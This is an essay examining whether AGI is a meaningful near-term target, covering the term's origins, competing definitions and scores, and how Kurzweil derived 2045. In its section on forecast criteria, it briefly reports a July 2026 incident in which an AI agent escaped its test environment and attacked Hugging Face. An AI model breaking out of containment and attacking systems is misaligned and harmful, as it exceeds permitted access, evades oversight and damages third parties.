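# Is artificial general intelligence a meaningful near-term target? Definitions, forecasts and Kurzweil's 2045 singularity

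## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system that can solve problems across the range of domains people can handle. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the observation that the field has no agreed definition. The wish to match human intelligence is older than the term AGI, and the paper traces it back at least to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name.

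More recently, people have also begun to predict when AGI will arrive and to write it into agreements. The best-known predictions are those of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045. Asking whether AGI is a meaningful near-term target means asking whether the term is definite enough to aim at and whether AGI is close enough to plan for. The answer may well depend on what someone wants to use the target for.

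### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played chess at the highest level and could do nothing else. An AGI could turn from chess to tax law to planning a delivery route without engineers building a new system for each.

Narrow and general AI differ in breadth. A narrow system can be far stronger than any person at its one task, and a general system could in principle be mediocre at everything. Breadth also comes in degrees, which causes much of the trouble with the term. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, concedes that "general" is a problematic word, because every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others and none will ever be totally general. People are not totally general either. So the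 "general" in AGI has to mean "general enough", and the rival definitions differ over how general a system must be and at what kinds of task.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written at the University of Maryland for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that machines able to copy themselves would set off an unstable arms race, and that advanced AI could do much the same even if the nanotechnology never worked. He needed a term for AI that could stand in for people throughout an economy and an army.

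Gubrud required the system to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, to be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that it need not copy the brain's design or be conscious, as long as it could replace people at work.

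Hardly anyone picked up the phrase. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but had nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

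Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" to mean roughly the same thing as AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the implied opposite, "weak AI", because it seemed needlessly insulting to the people who built a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. "Strong AI" also had a different meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. AGI, as Gubrud, Legg and Goertzel used the term, refers to what a system can do and leaves open whether it has a mind.

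Goertzel also liked the new name because it echoed the "g factor", psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But the echo ties the name to a disputed concept. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review a long line of criticism of g, including the point that many causes other than a single underlying ability could explain correlated test scores.

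### AGI, superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

Writers often fail to distinguish these four terms, which causes much of the confusion about dates. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, an intelligence explosion is a process, and a singularity is a period in history.

Superintelligence is the higher of the two levels. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an intellect far beyond the ablest people in almost every field, from science to social skills and general wisdom. An AGI that did the work of a competent accountant, nurse or engineer would fall well short of this definition.

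The gap between the two levels might not last long. Gubrud thought that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a computer does not tire, has direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and can be copied without putting each copy through twenty years of education. These are advantages of speed and numbers more than cleverness, so a sceptic can accept them all and still doubt that many fast copies of an ordinary mind would add up to an extraordinary one.

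The intelligence explosion is a proposed mechanism by which machines would close the gap with human intelligence and then far exceed it. The idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors. He called the first one "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

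The conclusion depends on a premise that the short version leaves out, which is that each round of improvement makes the next one possible and the gains don't shrink too quickly. If each new generation of machines added only half as much ability as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first step, so there would be self-improvement without an explosion. Good's argument also starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. The popular version starts with an AGI that is only as good as human engineers at designing AI, so it requires more improvement.

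In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The word's use for human history goes back to a conversation between two mathematicians, Ulam and John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled discussing the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two chose the word.

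Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought machines into the idea of the singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, quoted both Ulam and Good and joined the two ideas. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future would have to be discarded. Without such intelligence, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed.

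Vinge listed four ways a singularity might come about: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first requires anything like AGI, so a singularity, under the definition that made the term famous, could happen without it.

AGI could happen without a singularity. If a laboratory showed a system in 2032 that could do whatever a competent adult can do at a desk, many people would call it AGI. It would not be a superintelligence if it were no better than that adult. There would be no intelligence explosion if it sped up AI research only a little and the next advance were that much harder to find. And there would be no singularity if offices, courts and schools adopted it over thirty years, as they did electricity, though many jobs would change.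 Evidence for an early AGI is therefore not by itself evidence for superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or a singularity, each of which needs its own argument.

### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil, born in 1948, became known for machines that recognise printed text, including a reading machine for blind people that he unveiled in 1976. He has worked at Google since 2012. His forecasts reached a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, and he repeated the two main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024.

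Kurzweil's two dates refer to different events. He forecasts that AI will reach human level, which is roughly what others call AGI, by 2029, and that the singularity will follow in 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes the 2045 event as humans and computers essentially merging. Kurzweil got the later date by extrapolating the falling price of computation. One forecast could be wrong and the other right. AI might match people in 2029 without leading to a merger, or it might reach human level ten years late with a merger in 2045 still possible.

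Kurzweil's singularity also differs somewhat from Vinge's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, complained in 2007 that the word's various meanings contradict one another. Kurzweil extends his trend curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, whereas Vinge held that nobody can see past that point, and Good imagined a sudden upswing rather than a continuing trend. Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, so Kurzweil's readers have understood him to mean rather different events.

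### Three kinds of target

A target can be a goal that researchers work towards, an event that forecasters put a date on, or a condition that triggers a contract clause or policy rule. AGI is used as a target in all three senses, and each needs a different kind of definition.

As a research goal, AGI has to help people choose what to work on. DeepMind has described its long-term aim as solving intelligence by developing more general problem-solving systems, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in its 2018 charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A goal like this can guide research without a test for when it has been met. Suppose a laboratory with money for one project can either build a program that finds tumours on scans slightly better than the best existing program, or try to build a single system that learns to read scans, contracts and circuit diagrams.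 If it is aiming for generality, it will choose the second project, even if nobody there can say when the result would count as AGI. But without an agreed test, two members of the laboratory could not settle a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029.

A forecast event needs a resolution criterion, the rule by which outsiders decide whether the event has happened. A disagreement in the summer of 2026 shows why. In July an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview published soon afterwards that the world was now "in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same in reply to a post about recent AI advances, including the attack. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it was not, because a singularity would also require AI that set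 its own goals and could sustain itself, and these models had been trying to finish a task that people gave them. More facts about the attack would not have settled the disagreement, because Altman and Jackson were applying different rules.

A precise criterion solves this problem but can create another. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to walk into an average American home and make a cup of coffee. This test is excellent for forecasting because a judge could decide in an afternoon whether a machine had passed. It is a much weaker research goal, because a team could spend ten years building a robot that passes but can only handle kitchens and coffee machines, which would make it a narrow AI.

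A trigger is the most demanding role because it has direct consequences, such as a licence ending, a payment falling due or an inspection beginning. Somebody has to decide at the time whether the condition has been met, often using information that one party controls, and usually with that party's money at stake. For example, a law might oblige a developer to stop selling a system and submit to inspection on the day the system becomes AGI. Forecasters could wait five years, ask a panel of economists whether AGI had arrived in the disputed year, and then settle their bets. A regulator who waited that long would defeat the law's purpose. The developer would also have a strong incentive to find some task that its system still could not do.

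"Near-term" here means within about ten years of the date of writing, October 2026, so until about 2036. The starting date matters because a forecast of "ten years from now" never expires if its deadline moves each time it is repeated. In 1993 Vinge cited the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years. To avoid the same charge, he gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By the ten-year definition, Kurzweil's 2029 date is near-term, but his 2045 date will not be until 2035.

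## Definitions of AGI as general problem solving

A forecast date for AGI, such as 2029, means little without a definition of AGI. Most definitions start from the idea that a machine is generally intelligent if it can solve many different kinds of problems. This idea is forty years older than the term AGI, and a program from 1957 shows both its appeal and its main difficulty.

### The General Problem Solver

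Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) to explore how people solve problems and what all problem-solving has in common. In *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, Newell (1963) explained that GPS got its name because the team hoped it would handle a wide range of tasks and because much of its organisation did not depend on the task.

GPS worked by means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the desired one, picked a difference, and looked up an action that reduced that kind of difference. If the action could not yet be applied, the program made it a new goal to make the action applicable, and treated that goal in the same way.

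In Newell's example, GPS has to turn the logical formula R·(~P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. The first formula means "R, and if not P then Q", and the second means "Q or P, and R". The two are equivalent, but GPS can only get from one to the other using rules from a fixed list.

1. R comes first in the starting formula and last in the target. The rule for a difference in order swaps the two sides, which gives (~P⊃Q)·R.
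2. The right-hand sides now match, but on the left one formula has "if ... then" where the other has "or". GPS tries a rule that would need the left side in another form, finds that getting it into that form is no easier than the job in hand, and drops the rule. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", which gives (P∨Q)·R.
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives (Q∨P)·R, which is the target.

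The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* includes a trace of the program's steps that shows the rejected rule and the last two formulas.

The core of GPS contained only abstract objects, differences and operators, so the same method also works outside logic. In "missionaries and cannibals", a puzzle about ferrying two groups across a river without letting one outnumber the other, people on two riverbanks replace the formulas and boat trips replace the rules.

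But for each class of problem, programmers had to write what Newell called a task environment: the rules, the tests for spotting differences, the order in which to tackle those differences, and the table that matched them to rules. The version he described had two finished task environments, one for logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The logic part took up about 2,100 words of computer memory, compared with 4,700 for the general core.

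This is largely why a method so general in form solved few real problems. The people who wrote the table had already done much of the thinking. Longer problems also gave the program too many possibilities to search. If ten rules apply at every step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and a hundred billion billion of twenty. A table of differences reduces that number only as far as its writer understood the problem. For many problems, nobody can write the table. A head teacher who wants to turn round a failing school has no list of the differences between a bad school and a good one, let alone a rule for removing each.

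### Universal intelligence

A definition can avoid this trap by ignoring the method and measuring only how well a system performs and on how many kinds of problem. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes this approach nearly to its limit. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers. They summarized these as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote that as a formula.

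An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a rat or a person. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and receives a dollar if it is right. Always guessing one is the best policy if the coins are fair, but another guess may earn more if they are biased, and a good agent will learn this. The environment includes the goal because it determines what earns a reward, so almost any game, exam or job fits the scheme.

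The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

and its symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A trillion random digits have high complexity.
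- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong.

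Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, which give them weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 in the three environments also scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5.

Breadth therefore raises an agent's score only as much as the weights allow, and the total alone may not show whether an agent has breadth. The formula does limit how high a specialist can score. An agent that succeeds only in the simplest environment can score at most 0.5 out of a possible 0.875, and one that masters only the most complex of the three would score 0.125. Legg and Hutter drew the same conclusion about Deep Blue, which they ranked below a crude learner that only keeps a tally of which actions have brought rewards. Chess takes a fairly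 long program to describe, so its weight is small, and Deep Blue scores little in other environments.

The same weighting also makes nearly everything people care about count for very little. If simulating an accountant's office took a million bits, doing the job perfectly would add next to nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a very high score would have to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, which would make it powerful and flexible. But they suspected that people might not score very highly, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The scale therefore has no obvious point that marks "human level".

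The weights also depend on the language used to write the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that in another language the first environment takes 3 bits and the third takes 1. The specialist now scores 0.125 and the generalist 0.65, although neither has changed. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly capable agents, but conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the breadth of their definition but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for it. Without Occam's razor, there would be no reason for these weights, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the problems a machine meets will have short descriptions.

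No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K in every case. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. With perhaps a thousand more bits, it could go through strings of digits in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million. But then a program of 11,000 bits would have printed that string, so the string's complexity would be at most about 11,000. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

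Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure can only be approximated. They suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter had expected this difficulty and did not see it as a reason to change the definition. Similarly, mathematicians define randomness in a way that no finite set of tests can fully check, but they still use such tests.

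### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that tests of skill can't distinguish a system that learns fast from one that was given the answers, because engineers can use built-in knowledge or practice to push a system to almost any level of skill at a task chosen in advance. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old.

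Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. They would score equally on a test of skill. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided its makers did not build in the strategy. GPS would do badly by this definition because its programmers supplied so much of what it needed for each class of puzzle.

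Efficiency was already a point of dispute. Legg and Hutter quote a definition Kurzweil published in 2000, in which intelligence is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, in achieving goals, but they thought resource limits had no place in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their example concerns hardware, whereas Chollet's definition concerns knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's own measure also favours agents that learn quickly from data, because a slow learner misses rewards while it learns.

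Current arguments about language models, the systems behind chatbots, involve the same disagreement. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and that it should learn and reason much better than people do after reading far less. A defender of today's models can reply that an employer who needs a contract checked doesn't care how many contracts the checker has read. That is a good reply if AGI means being useful, but it doesn't address tasks for which no training data exists.

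Applying Chollet's definition requires knowing what a system was trained on, but companies rarely publish their training data in full. To get around this, Chollet wrote visual puzzles meant to be new to everyone who attempts them, which are the basis of the ARC-AGI tests. The definition has no pass mark, although human learning efficiency is the natural comparison.

### Outperforming people at work

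OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Gubrud's 1997 definition, which was also based on replacing people at their jobs. OpenAI's definition suits anyone who worries about employment or wants to know when AI will transform the economy, because it refers directly to work.

It is less clear how anyone would check whether a system meets the charter's definition. Suppose an AI system does every desk job better than people but can't do any manual job, and that desk jobs make up 45 per cent of jobs but 60 per cent of wages. The system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of jobs. The charter doesn't specify which measure to use, or whether the system has to outperform the average worker or the best.

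The list of valuable work also changes as machines improve. In 1800 most people worked on the land. Machines now do much of that work better than they did, and people have moved to other jobs. If people keep moving in this way, the remaining valuable work will always be whatever machines still do badly, and the threshold for AGI will keep moving further away as AI advances. Fixing the list of occupations at a given date would solve this, but machines would then be tested on the work of a past economy.

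Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe two definitions related to the charter's. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. This measures degrees of progress, whereas the charter sets a single threshold, but it requires deciding how to count jobs. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a system can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. An accountant could check the result quickly, but a narrow trading program might pass with some luck.

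### A grid of performance and generality

When people disagree about whether AGI has arrived, often some are talking about how many tasks a system can attempt and others about how well it does them. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates the two in a grid, with columns for narrow and general systems and a row for each level of performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" means the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" better than everyone. Above "emerging", the comparison is with people who have the skill in question, so a competent translation system has to match the median translator.

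On this grid, Deep Blue is at the virtuoso level in the narrow column, and Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level in the general column. They thought the competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

The grid helps explain some disagreements about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He was defining AGI by the grid's column, which shows how general a system is. He added that many people now use "AGI" for something nearer to superintelligence. They mean the bottom right-hand corner of the grid, where a system is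 both general and superhuman.

However, the grid does not specify a set of tasks or how many of them a system must pass to count as general. That number would determine where to place a system that matches an expert at half the tasks on a list and a beginner at the rest. Morris and colleagues also left out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find that exclusion puzzling, since physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones.

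### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put a number on AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the researchers took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and an AI that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

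Each ability breaks down into smaller ones with sample tasks. For general knowledge, a tester might ask what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. For long-term memory storage, a user might ask the system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
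|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Memory storage, the ability to go on learning from experience, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. Musser reports that OpenAI described AGI as possibly here or imminent when it released a newer model, Astra, in September 2026. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, so its 57 per cent score from 2025 doesn't represent the state of AI today.

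Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5 would score 74 per cent on the same results. Adding the scores also fits poorly with the paper's own comparison of a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

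Hendrycks and colleagues don't accept workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", as substitutes for missing abilities. For example, a model that can't store memories can take in a very long text at once, including everything the user said last week, and a model with unreliable recall can search the web. Excluding these workarounds is reasonable if the question is whether the machine has a mind organised like ours. The case is weaker if the question is whether it can do the work, since people also keep diaries and look things up, and we don't consider them less capable for it.

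Long before this scheme existed, Legg and Hutter doubted that tests designed for people would work on machines. Any person who takes an intelligence test can also do many things that aren't on it. A computer might get a respectable score with only special programs for number sequences, shape puzzles and analogies, and be able to do almost nothing else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to this family of definitions. A standard procedure lets different testers repeat a test, but doesn't establish that the test measures the same property in a machine as in a person. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good working memory for other purposes too, whereas a program that can do so may just have stored the digits.

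Hendrycks and colleagues guard against part of this by defining tasks rather than fixed sets of questions. They advise testers to reword questions or use new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. But people then have to grade the system by hand, and two graders may arrive at different totals.

### Value judgements in the definitions

Every one of these definitions required somebody to decide what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that this is unavoidable because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that people use to describe something and approve of it at the same time. For example, a doctor who calls a patient healthy reports facts about the patient's body and also judges that its condition is good. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise partly means saying that it is worth having, so people with different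 values will draw the boundary in different places.

The charter defines AGI by paid work, so it ranks caring for one's own children below doing the same work for a wage. Morris and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical skill, so plumbing doesn't count towards general intelligence. Legg and Hutter called their formula free of subjective criteria, but *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case of presuming neutrality, one of several traps it identifies in work on AGI. The toy example gives this criticism some support, because somebody has to choose the reference machine, and with only three environments that choice can turn a tie into a large lead.

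"General" is as hard to define as "intelligence". The 2025 paper lists eight meanings of it in AI research, including success at many tasks, the capacity to learn any task, success on data unlike the training data, and a general way of representing problems inside the system. GPS represented problems in a general way but could do very few tasks. A language model may handle thousands of tasks and still fail on one that differs from everything in its training. Sam Altman, whose company's charter contains the best-known definition of AGI, told CNBC in 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

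The usual reply is that a definition can be useful without being the only right one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who go on to criticise this argument, explain that researchers can adopt a standard to compare systems consistently without claiming that it captures what intelligence really is. Morris and colleagues were inspired by the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which let a buyer and a manufacturer mean the same thing by "level 3". Similarly, anyone who rejects the weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose can still see that GPT-5 outscored GPT-4, since it did at least as well on all ten abilities.

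Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that supposedly neutral standards don't stay neutral. Morris and colleagues asked for a common language that people could put into practice, then argued for including tasks that people value for more than economic reasons, even where these are harder to measure, which is a choice about what is worth building. The objection is right that definitions come from such choices, but a stated definition can still be useful if its values fit its purpose. An economist forecasting wages has good reason to count paid work and ignore musical judgement. A manager who wants an assistant that remembers last month's decisions should give more weight to the zero for memory storage than to the total score.

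The table compares the five definitions on what they measure and how far someone outside the developer could apply them.

| Definition | What it measures | Is there a threshold? | Could an outsider apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward across all computable environments, with most weight on simple ones | No | Only roughly, because nobody can compute K exactly |
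| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | How little prior knowledge and practice a system needs to learn new tasks | No, though human learners offer a comparison | Partly, but a full assessment needs details of the system's training |
| OpenAI charter | Performance against people at economically valuable work | Yes, "most" such work | Only after choosing a list of work and a way to count it |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Percentile among skilled adults, in narrow or general use | Several, with "competent" nearest to the usual idea of AGI | Yes, once someone supplies the tasks and decides how many a system must pass |
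| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes, 100 per cent | Yes, though graders may disagree |

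## How Kurzweil calculated 2045

Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by plotting how much computation $1,000 buys, measured in calculations per second (cps), and asking when it would far exceed the capacity of human brains.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology speeds up because people use the products of one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new chips using software that runs on existing chips, so better chips also speed up the design work. He claimed that any evolutionary process works this way, and he considered technology a continuation of biological evolution. In his account, the results grow exponentially, meaning they multiply by a fixed factor in each period of time.

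He then added a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving computing as it gets cheaper. The rate of exponential growth therefore also grows exponentially, which is called double exponential growth.

Exponential growth usually ends, and Kurzweil himself gave the standard example of rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until they run short of food and space. He expected the shrinking of transistors, known as Moore's law, to end by 2019, but he thought computing as a whole would keep improving. Each method of computing improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and a new method takes over as the old one levels off. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

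His evidence was a graph of the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, drawn on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth forms a straight line. The points curved upwards because the doubling time had shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by the time he wrote.

The trend had therefore continued through four changes of method, which is some reason to expect it to continue through a fifth, but doesn't prove that the fifth will arrive on time. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform 10^42 cps without giving off much heat, far more than the 10^26 cps for $1,000 that his forecast for 2045 needs. That removes one physical reason for the growth to stop, but it doesn't show how long engineers will take to build what physics allows.

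### The equations

Kurzweil turned the two loops into a small model in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the power of computation per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c1, c2 and so on are constants. The first loop has two equations:

V = c1 × W

dW/dt = c2 × V

The first means that computers improve in proportion to knowledge. The second means that people add to their knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of their computers. Putting the first into the second gives

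dW/dt = c1 × c2 × W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like savings at compound interest. If W0 is the knowledge at the start, the solution is W = W0 × e^(c1 × c2 × t), and V grows at the same rate.

For the second loop, Kurzweil let the resources that people spend on computation, N, grow exponentially too, so that N = c3 × e^(c4 × t). New knowledge now depends on how much computing people can afford as well as on how powerful each dollar's worth is:

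dW/dt = c2 × N × V = c1 × c2 × c3 × e^(c4 × t) × W

The solution is W = W0 × exp((c1 × c2 × c3 / c4) × e^(c4 × t)), an exponential inside an exponential. In the savings account, the interest rate would itself grow exponentially.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that twice as much computing always brings discoveries twice as fast, however many discoveries people have already made. If ideas get harder to find, and doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the computing, then the first loop makes knowledge grow only with the square of time, not exponentially. Kurzweil thought his assumption cautious because separate improvements multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double the speed will together quadruple it. The equations can't show whether he was right, so the support has to come from the record of the 49 machines, which also reflects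 a century of growth in the number of engineers and the money behind them.

Kurzweil also considered a slightly stronger feedback, dW/dt = W^2. If W starts at 1, it reaches 2 when t is 0.5 and 10 when t is 0.9, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and its date follows from the equation. He rejected equations of this kind because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far fitted a double exponential, which gets very large but is finite at every date.

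Kurzweil's singularity is therefore a metaphor. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he told the writer Kevin Kelly that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, and agreed that the singularity is "not a discrete event". A smooth curve has no point at which the singularity happens. It can show when people will be able to afford a given amount of computing, but to get a date, somebody has to decide how much computing is enough.

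### The fitted curve

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his twentieth-century data:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The year 2023 is 1.23 centuries after 1900. The ratio 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves an exponent of 16.03. So the curve predicts that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 cps in 2023.

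The same steps give 10^−5 cps for 1900, when a $1,000 machine would have needed more than a day for one calculation, and about 2.5 billion cps for 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over fourteen months in 2000, and would be about eight months in 2045. From around 2015, the forecast relies on doubling times of less than a year, shorter than any Kurzweil had found in his data.

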